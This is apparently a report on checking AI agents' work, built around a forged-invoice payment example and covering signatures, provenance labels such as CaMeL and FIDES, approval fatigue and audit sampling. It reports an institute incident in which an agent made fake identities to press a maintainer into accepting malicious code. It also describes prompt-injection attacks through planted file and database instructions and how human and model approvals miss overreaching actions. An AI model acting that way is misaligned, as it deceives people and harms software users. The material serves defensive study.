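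A tool called comparator addresses several of these problems. A person who wants a theorem proved writes the statement in a separate file, so the producer can write the whole proof without choosing what it must prove. The tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Reservoir, the Lean community's package index, lists a proof about distances between points that someone checked this way. Rute (2025), on a Lean discussion forum, describes a similar wish for standard files of open problems, so that anyone could quickly see whether a claimed solution had failed to compile, changed the theorem or added axioms.

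### Summaries, advice and judgements of quality

Many outputs have no equivalent of a kernel or a ledger. Suppose the company asks a model to summarise a 40-page supply contract with Harlow. No program can determine whether the summary is good, because that depends on what the reader needs to know. But the company can check some of the summary's claims separately.

The model should attach an exact quotation and a page number to each claim. Ordinary code can then fetch the contract from the company's files and search for the quotation. The code shouldn't use a copy that the model supplies, because the model could have altered it. This check reliably catches invented quotations, and it is independent by all three tests if the model can't change the stored contract or skip the search.

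A quotation can be real and still not support the claim. A contract may state that payment is due within 60 days, and the next sentence may reduce this to 14 days after a late payment. Someone has to read the surrounding passage and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. A model can do this first, but it then has the same weaknesses as any other reviewer that reads the source. A person can repeat the check quickly because it involves only one claim and one paragraph.

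Checking quotations also can't reveal what a summary leaves out, such as a large penalty for cancelling early, even if every sentence is accurate. The company can reduce this risk by listing in advance the points that every contract summary must cover, such as price, notice period and penalties. The model then has to give a quotation for each point or mark it as not found. A person can search the contract for the missing items, though a term that nobody listed may still go unnoticed.

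Some parts of advice can also be checked. If a model recommends replacing Harlow with a cheaper supplier, the company can confirm both prices and recalculate the saving. It can also record the model's prediction, such as fewer late deliveries, and compare it with the next year's results. But no calculation can settle whether saving €2,000 is worth ending a good relationship with a supplier, and a second model's agreement would only be another opinion.

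## Checking where inputs come from and whether they are true

Even a perfect comparison of the agent's record with the wrong-account invoice approves the payment, because the false number is in both. To rely on the invoice itself, the company needs answers to four questions:

1. Is the invoice unaltered?
2. Who sent it?
3. Was the sender entitled to say what it says?
4. Is it true?

A genuine email can come from someone who isn't entitled to make the claim in it, and an entitled sender can still be wrong. Harlow is entitled to announce where it banks, but a rival paper company isn't, even if its email is genuine. Harlow's bookkeeper may be the right person to send new bank details and still mistype them or send those of a personal account.

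### Signatures, email authentication and content credentials

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed and whose key signed it. Harlow's software first reduces the invoice to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one digit. It then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only Harlow should have, to produce the signature. The company's software computes the hash again from the file it received and tests the signature with Harlow's public key, which anyone may have:

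Verify(public key, hash of the received file, signature) = yes or no

A yes means that someone with Harlow's private key signed exactly this file. The company also needs to know that the public key is Harlow's. Usually a certification authority checks who the applicant is and issues a certificate that ties that identity to the key. For a website, the authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name, according to C2PA, a standards group. A thief who registers a domain name that looks like Harlow's can therefore get a valid certificate for it.

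Email authentication uses three standards to check the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs the message. DMARC then checks that the domain the reader sees matches one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed, and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails. Costa and colleagues mention DMARC as a possible reason for an agent to trust the sender's address on an email, but it gives the agent no reason to trust the body.

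The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025) applies signatures to photos, videos and documents. Its Content Credentials are signed records, attached to a file, of what produced it and how someone edited it. The standard sets requirements for the file format and for the tools that write and read these records. C2PA also has a trust list of signers and another of time-stamp authorities, which vouch for when a signature existed. If a thief steals a signing key in June, a time stamp can show that a signature already existed in May and is therefore still good evidence.

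Verifying the source of content does not make it accurate. The European Broadcasting Union's report on the C2PA standard (EBU, 2025) distinguishes tools that help journalists verify content from measures that guarantee it came from a trusted source, and puts C2PA in the second group. A photo of a staged scene, for example, can have valid credentials. The same limit applies to the notes that agents store for later use. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), tamper-evident formats can reveal that a stored entry has changed but not that its content is harmful.

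| Check | Is it unaltered? | Who sent it? | Was the sender entitled to say it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes, since signing | Someone with the private key | No answer | No answer |
| Email authentication | Yes, for the parts the server signed | Someone who can send mail from that domain | No answer | No answer |
| Content Credentials | Yes, since signing | The signer, who may be a company or the maker of a tool | No answer | No answer |
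| Call to a number already on file | No answer | Someone who answers Harlow's phone | Yes, if that person handles Harlow's accounts | Usually |

### A thief in the supplier's mailbox

Suppose a thief steals the password of Harlow's bookkeeper. The thief reads the mailbox for a week, finds the €4,180 bill, and replies in the same conversation with a corrected invoice and a note that Harlow has changed banks.

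The email comes from Harlow's own server, so it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If the bookkeeper's mail program signs outgoing messages automatically, the thief's message has a valid signature too. The invoice may even have valid Content Credentials, if the thief can use Harlow's invoicing software. Every check has worked correctly, since the message is unaltered and did come from Harlow's email account. But the thief isn't entitled to speak for Harlow, and the bank account number is false.

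A signature would help if Harlow kept the private key on a separate device that the thief couldn't use, and if the company refused unsigned invoices. Most small suppliers probably don't sign invoices, so a company with that rule would reject many genuine bills. Email authentication is still worth having, since it stops a stranger from putting Harlow's exact address on a forged email. The thief then has to break into a mailbox or use a lookalike domain, and software can catch a lookalike by comparing the sender's domain with the one on file.

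### Calling a number already on file

Investigators call this fraud business email compromise. Criminals take over or imitate a business's email account, usually to obtain a payment. IC3 (2026), the annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025. CyberScoop reports that losses came to almost $3.05 billion, mostly by wire transfer. That averages about $123,000 per complaint, though a few very large thefts may account for much of the total. Only investment fraud caused larger losses in IC3's table.

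The FBI advises businesses to verify any change of account number with the person who requested it, face to face or by phone. It also urges people to resist pressure to act quickly, according to *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*, a local summary of the 2025 figures.

The check works because it uses a channel the thief doesn't control. Before changing the bank details, someone at the company phones Harlow on a number that was on file before the request arrived. The number printed on the invoice can't be trusted, because whoever forged the account number could also have forged the phone number. Replying to the email wouldn't help either, because the thief is reading the mailbox.

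The company should also place the call itself. Scammers now use cloned voices, so an incoming call from someone who sounds like Harlow's bookkeeper proves little. When the company dials, a thief has to be able to answer Harlow's phone. The caller should ask Harlow to read out its account number, because a busy employee may say yes to a number someone else reads out. If the company automates the call, ordinary software should supply the phone number from the supplier file, since an agent choosing the number might pick the one on the invoice.

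A thief can prepare for the call by emailing a new phone number in March and new bank details in April, so the company needs to protect changes to contact details as carefully as changes to account numbers. A criminal can also take over a mobile number through SIM swapping, which means persuading a phone company to move the number to another phone. And a dishonest bookkeeper at Harlow could confirm a false account in person. But these attacks all require more than a stolen password, and the call takes a few minutes and is needed only when a supplier changes banks, which is rare.

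### When several sources agree

The company could also look for other sources that give the same account number. Their agreement is stronger evidence the less likely they would be to give that number if it were false.

Suppose Harlow's website lists the new account. If Harlow really has changed banks, assume that the website is certain to show the new number. If the request is fraudulent, assume that the thief has managed to alter the website in one case out of ten. Finding the number there then multiplies the odds that the change is genuine by

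P(website shows it | genuine) / P(website shows it | fraud) = 1 / 0.1 = 10

A trade directory that gathers its information separately, and is just as hard to alter, would multiply the odds by another 10, for a total of 100. But if the directory copies Harlow's website every night, it shows the false number whenever the website does. Its agreement then leaves the total at 10, no matter how many other directories also copy the website. Before counting sources, the company has to find out where each one got the number.

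Sources that look separate can also belong to one party. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case, found in July 2026, from its tests of how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In one run, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its investigation found no resulting harm, and it cautions that it saw only a few such events under very specific conditions.

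The fake accounts were meant to look like support from several people, but all the support came from one agent. An agent can create new accounts with almost no effort, so their number is very weak evidence. The code was harder to disguise, because a maintainer can read it or run it in isolation, and the number of accounts recommending it doesn't change the result.

Besides the company's own records, the bank that holds the account is a useful source for checking an invoice. Banks in the euro area now have to offer to check for payers whether the payee's name matches the account, which would expose an account in a stranger's name. This check is weaker against a thief who has registered a company with a name very close to Harlow's.

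### Labels that follow the data

An agent can't confirm every value it reads with a phone call, but developers can control what each value is allowed to cause. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, label each value with its provenance (where it came from and who could have changed it), then check a policy before the agent acts.

CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses a weakness in privilege separation. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness with an example from their paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Only the quarantined model reads the notes, but an attacker who has edited them can make it return a different address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

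In CaMeL, the invoice agent would work like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the company's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the invoice, asks a quarantined model for the account number and amount, and calls the payment tool.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values each variable depends on. The invoice came from outside, so the account number taken from it also counts as coming from outside.
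3. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter compares those origins with a policy. The policy might allow payments only to accounts from the company's supplier list.
4. If the account number fails the check, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks a person.

Even if the quarantined model is completely deceived, the check gives the same result, because the label depends on where the number came from, not on how the invoice describes itself.

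FIDES, the Microsoft system from Costa and colleagues, gives each value one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality, such as a list of people who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and only people who could read both may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his email. One message, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. The permitted readers of anything based on both messages are

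{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send its reply to Marco without asking. Nobody in this example is attacking anyone, and the label prevents the leak anyway.

Unlike CaMeL, which writes its whole program in advance, FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one action at a time. Once the model has read an untrusted email, that email could influence every later decision, so all of the model's later actions count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores a value in a variable, without showing it to the model, whenever seeing it would make the model's context less trusted or more confidential. A policy can also set different rules for each of a tool's arguments. For a payment tool, it could require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted reason for payment, since the reason doesn't determine where the money goes.

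### How much usefulness the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) later ran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models, and compared it with Randori, their own agent, which uses similar labels. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each system completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The figures in the first two rows are simple averages over AgentDojo's four settings, and their attack counts exclude cases the benchmark had misjudged.

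| System | Tasks completed, policy checks off | Tasks completed, policy checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o, four settings | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o, four settings | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5, banking | 70.8% | 37.5% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |
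| Randori, GPT-5.2, banking | Not tested | 75.0% | Not tested | 2 of 432 |

With its checks on, FIDES completed about two-fifths fewer tasks than an ordinary agent with no protection. When the ordinary agent was put under the same policies, FIDES did better than it by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1, which was better at working with hidden variables. CaMeL's results depend on the version and the set-up. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran CaMeL on the full benchmark through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

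The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its own tests because frontier models now resist the benchmark's stock attacks without any defence. Much of the protection also comes from the fixed plan rather than the labels. Garby and colleagues point out that for 97 of the 144 banking pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The better argument for these systems is that their policy checks run in ordinary code, so making an attack more persuasive doesn't change the result.

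The policies deliberately forbid most of the lost tasks. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying the bill in it. A strict policy blocks these tasks because the file is untrusted. The invoice agent has this kind of job, so a strict policy would never let it pay into an account whose number it had read in an email, which is right if nobody has verified the number. The agent could still pay Harlow if the account number came from the company's supplier list, so a company with a good list should lose far fewer tasks than these figures suggest.

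### How labels get lost or spread too far

Labels protect a system only as far as the software keeps track of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

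The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats any request as coming from its user, so its privileged model treated the planted instruction as trusted and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. To prevent it, they propose a protocol that sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that labels are preserved when one agent passes data to another. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new protocol. Agents completed fewer tasks with the protocol, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

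Secrets can also leak in subtler ways inside a single agent. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a line that depends on a secret changes it. Garby and colleagues wrote a program in which a large bank balance caused the interpreter to skip a line, leaving a variable unchanged. The variable's value then revealed that the balance was large, but CaMeL still labeled it public because no line had changed it. Another of their programs could recover a secret one bit at a time by checking whether the policy had blocked each attempt. Randori's language rules out leaks like the one from the skipped line, and its developers proved this in Lean.

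Under stricter labelling, where everything that derives from untrusted data stays untrusted, the label gradually spreads through the system until the agents can do very little. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in systems of different sizes and layouts. The layout made a large difference, but no design avoided the problem completely. They conclude that such systems also need safe ways to remove labels.

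Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its framework for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists label creep among FIDES's current limits, in which one untrusted item makes the rest of a run untrusted unless the developer removes it. The release also treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted. A developer who connects a new mail tool to the invoice agent and forgets to label its output would get no protection from forged invoices and no error message. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted by default would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that.

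### What a correct label leaves open

Randori's two failures in 432 runs with GPT-5.2 involved the same task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. This is the same problem as the wrong-account invoice. Randori lets its plan "endorse" an untrusted value, which means accepting it for a trusted purpose, and the plan had endorsed the file because the user's task required it. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but also couldn't complete the task when the file was genuine.

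Garby and colleagues call such attacks "semantic in nature" and consider them beyond the reach of label-based defences. CaMeL's developers had already excluded them from their threat model. Labels can control whether an untrusted file may cause a payment, but they don't help the agent tell a true payment request from a false one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a further difficulty for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. A policy can restrict who may receive a payment, but a click has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to write a policy about what a click may do.

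A label can also correctly identify where a value came from but overstate how trustworthy it is. The version that Microsoft built with GitHub labels files from public code repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. If an employee saves Harlow's forged invoice in a private repository, the agent will treat it as trusted, even though an outsider wrote it. Likewise, if a clerk believes the thief's email and enters the new account number in the supplier list, the number gets a trusted label, and CaMeL and FIDES would both allow the payment.

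Both systems also focus on actions, but untrusted text can do harm without causing one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. Suppose the thief's email leads the agent to report that Harlow has confirmed its new bank details by phone. The agent hasn't paid anyone or broken any policy, but the clerk who reads the report may decide there is no need to call.

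## Human review, sampling and cost in a working procedure

If a clerk approves a payment because the agent reported a phone call that never took place, the company has a human approval on file but no independent check. A person can pass all three tests of independence. The clerk can phone Harlow or open the purchasing records, makes different mistakes from a language model, and can refuse a payment without being overridden by the agent. But the clerk passes the evidence test only by using outside evidence, and many approval systems make that difficult.

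### What the person sees

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most approval requests in real products show one line of raw command, and some only ask whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

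The question "Pay Harlow Paper €4,180?" has the same defect. The clerk could judge the payment much better if the screen showed the account number from the invoice beside the one in the supplier file.

Watching an agent can also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each did eight web tasks alone and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Every site contained a manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box. In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four and less often in two, although only about 11 people did each task in each condition. When supervising, they succeeded partly by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, and one said of the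 products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones".

### Approval by habit

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when a system asks for permission too often. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests. By August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more suggestive, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but they do seem to read it. By June, 62% of users had also at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

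Anthropic then tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, the company's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

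A careful employee would probably do better than 13.6%, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. But in this test, their review would have added little to the automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real use during May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Actions that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, such as deleting rows from a working database, counted as seriously harmful. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

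These are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, so they don't directly measure how common such harm is overall. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each group the system flagged. If it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would have occurred in 0.63 manual sessions per 1,000 and 0.72 automatic ones. The automatic sessions would then have the higher rate, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions.

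The groups could differ in other ways because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database, who would have more opportunities to cause serious harm, may prefer to approve each step. Manual sessions may also include commands that nobody looked at, since about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The figures are still worth considering, but others should repeat the comparison. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but asks for more independent confirmation of how well it resists prompt injection. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems.

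### Independent studies of approval

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic reviewers in three products on tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. The reviewers approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised: 13 of 24 in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Qwen Code and 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex.

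For 132 of these 143 actions, neither the user's request nor the tools' output contained a rule against the action, so a human reviewer might not have known of one either. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the model reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 complete reruns with the limits stated, the agents never proposed an action outside them. The study didn't include human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people or models approve more carefully. Its results do give the invoice company a reason to write down exactly what the agent may pay.

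In a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action.

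| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because they saw each action described in plain language. They also distinguished between actions. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels, so some approvals may reflect what people wanted. But people weren't stricter when they got fewer requests, and the written rules helped little because 81% of the rules were "ask". Yan recruited part of the third group later, so its results are less certain.

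Habit also seems to develop over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Approvals of AI-written code may have risen because the code improved, which Yu and colleagues couldn't measure. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure.

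### What a random audit can find

A company that can't examine every payment carefully can examine a random sample. Auditors use discovery sampling to find out whether a rare error or fraud occurs at all in a set of records (AccountingTools, *Discovery sampling definition*).

If a share p of payments is wrong, the chance that n random payments are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment, the company needs

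(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 1%, the smallest n is 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

| Share of payments that are wrong | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 299 sampled payments are correct, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its payments are wrong. In a year with 20,000 payments, almost 200 could still be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong payment. An auditor who notices only 13.6% of them, the rate for Anthropic's testers, would need about 2,200 cases if 1% of payments are wrong. An auditor who compares the agent's records only with the invoices will not find a wrong account, however large the sample.

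Random audits work well for ordinary mistakes because these recur, but they rarely catch a single forgery. If one payment in 10,000 went to a criminal, a sample of 299 would have a 3% chance of including it. The company would need to check 9,500 payments for a 95% chance, and the money would already be gone by then. A clean audit also can't predict an attack, since last year's payments may all be correct only because nobody tried to forge one.

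The company should therefore choose some cases by risk: every change of bank details, every first payment to a new supplier and every unusually large amount. It can also plant its own forgeries, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. If it plants 59 forgeries and staff catch them all, it can be 95% confident that staff miss fewer than 5% of forgeries of that kind. The test doesn't cover other kinds that a criminal may invent.

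A tip from someone who notices something odd may be more useful than an audit. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that, in 2,402 cases of insider fraud, tips uncovered the fraud almost three times as often as internal audits, the next most common method. Harlow would presumably complain if its €4,180 never arrived, but perhaps not for weeks.

### How many human checks a model can replace

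Human checking is expensive, so to estimate how often the agent is right, a company might have a model judge thousands of records and a person check a few hundred. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how much work this saves.

Let s be 1 if a record is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict in the same form. The judge scores N records, and both the judge and a person score another n. A standard estimate of the agent's accuracy is

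(average of s̃ over the N records) + (average of s − s̃ over the n records)

Suppose the judge approves 97% of 10,000 records. In a separate sample of 300, it approves 96%, but the person finds only 94% correct. The judge's approval rate in the sample was 2 percentage points too high, so the estimate is that 95% of the 10,000 records are correct.

Write ρ for the correlation between s and s̃. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method of this kind can make n human labels worth more than τ times as many, where

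τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then prove that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges, ρ² is at most 0.5. So τ is at most 2, and the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. More verdicts from the same judge don't raise this limit.

A judge that approves everything helps explain this result. If the agent is right 95% of the time, so is this judge, though its verdicts contain no information. A useful judge with the same accuracy might flag every wrong record and an equal number of correct ones. The formula then gives ρ² ≈ 0.47 and τ ≈ 1.9, so 300 human labels would be equivalent to about 570.

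In tests on two public benchmarks, the gain was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit is higher if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, Dorner and colleagues' limit for their main method rises to four.

The theorem is about estimating an average, so a judge that saves few labels could still catch some individual errors. The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct, which they won't always be if the clerk checks records only against the invoices.

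### The assembled invoice procedure

The company can now combine these checks, relying on people only where they have something to add.

1. **Reading:** a model without a payment tool reads the invoice. It returns a supplier number, an order number, the amount and the account number printed on the page.
2. **Account:** the payment software takes the payee's account from the supplier file. If the number from the invoice differs, it holds the payment.
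3. **Amount:** ordinary code compares the amount with the purchase order and delivery record, and confirms that the company hasn't already paid the bill.
4. **Changes:** before anyone edits a supplier's bank details, an employee confirms them by calling a phone number already on file.
5. **Sorting:** a reviewer model puts the held cases in order of urgency and may hold further payments. It can't release any.
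6. **Exceptions:** a person decides the held cases, with the company's own records on the screen.

If either forgery leads the reading model to return the criminal's account number, that number won't match the one on file, and the software will hold the payment. Even if the comparison failed, the €4,180 would go to Harlow's real account, because the software never pays into an account taken from an invoice.

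| Step | Hidden instructions | Wrong account number | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account from the file | Stops the theft | Stops the theft | Keeping the file accurate and restricting who can edit it | A false entry in the file |
| Amount matched by code | Doesn't stop it, as the amount is right | Doesn't stop it, for the same reason | An order and a delivery record for each purchase | Errors in those records |
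| Phone confirmation | Stops a follow-up request to change the file | Stops the same request | A few minutes per change and some late payments | A dishonest supplier employee or a hijacked phone line |
| Sorting by a model | May notice the mismatch, but may also obey | Can't recognise the false number from the page | One more model call and some false alarms | An attacker can affect the order of cases |
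| Person for exceptions | Investigates the hold | Investigates the hold | Staff time | Approval by habit |

Matching the amount would not stop either theft here, but it would catch a hidden instruction to pay €41,800. The supplier file is the main safeguard against both forgeries, and the phone call protects the file.

The staff time required depends on how many payments the software holds. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, the checks hold 2% of them, and each held invoice takes 15 minutes to resolve, review takes five hours a month. If one real forgery arrives each year, the clerk will see about 240 harmless cases for every dangerous one, and that kind of work leads people to approve cases by habit.

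The procedure shouldn't depend on the clerk staying suspicious through all 240. Before releasing a payment to a new account, the software could require the clerk to type in the account number that Harlow reads out over the phone, then compare it with the requested change. A tired clerk can click "approve" without thinking, but would have to make the call or invent a number to complete this step. An attacker might also send many odd invoices to wear the clerk down, so unresolved cases should stay on hold however long the queue becomes.

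### Choosing how deeply to check

A check is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss:

cost of the check < p × d × L

Here p is the chance that an action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that the check catches, and L is the loss the company can't recover. If a ten-minute call costs €7 in wages, reliably catches fraud and protects a €4,180 payment, it saves more than it costs when more than about one request in 600 is fraudulent. The call would save even more than this calculation shows, because a false account in the file would also receive Harlow's later payments.

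A random audit lets the company estimate p for ordinary mistakes but not for attacks, because a criminal who finds a gap will use it again. For any action that an outsider can influence, the company should therefore set L to the total loss before someone would notice.

A simple rule is to decide how thoroughly to check based on the size of that loss and how easily the company can undo the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the same two criteria to decide which actions software should block, allow or refer to a person.

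| Possible loss | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Format check, same-model review and an occasional sample | Checks in ordinary code, with limits on the amount and the number of actions |
| Large | Checks in ordinary code and a delay before the action takes effect | Independent evidence for every case, and a person for exceptions |

Most payments belong in the bottom right. In the insider frauds CFO Brew describes, 56% of the companies recovered nothing, and there's little reason to expect that recovering money from a stranger abroad would be easier.

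Only a small share of agent actions may need this much checking. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The sample leans towards software work, and the company couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. But if the true figure is close to that, people could stop approving the other actions one at a time and give the irreversible ones much more attention.

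### Where cheap checks are enough

Suppose another agent sorts 10,000 of the company's emails a month into folders and puts 1% in the wrong one. Correcting those 100 mistakes at two minutes each would take a little over three hours, while having a person review every email for 30 seconds would take 83 hours. A format check that permits only existing folders, perhaps with a second call to the same model, is the better choice, even though neither the check nor the second call is independent. Claude Code similarly lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the automatic reviewer, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits later.

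This argument depends on someone noticing the mistakes. A misfiled invoice is easy to move, but someone has to find it before the supplier stops deliveries. The possible loss also depends on how the output is used. If the sorting agent is also allowed to copy new phone numbers from emails into the supplier file, cheap checks are no longer enough, because the company uses those numbers to confirm changes of bank details.
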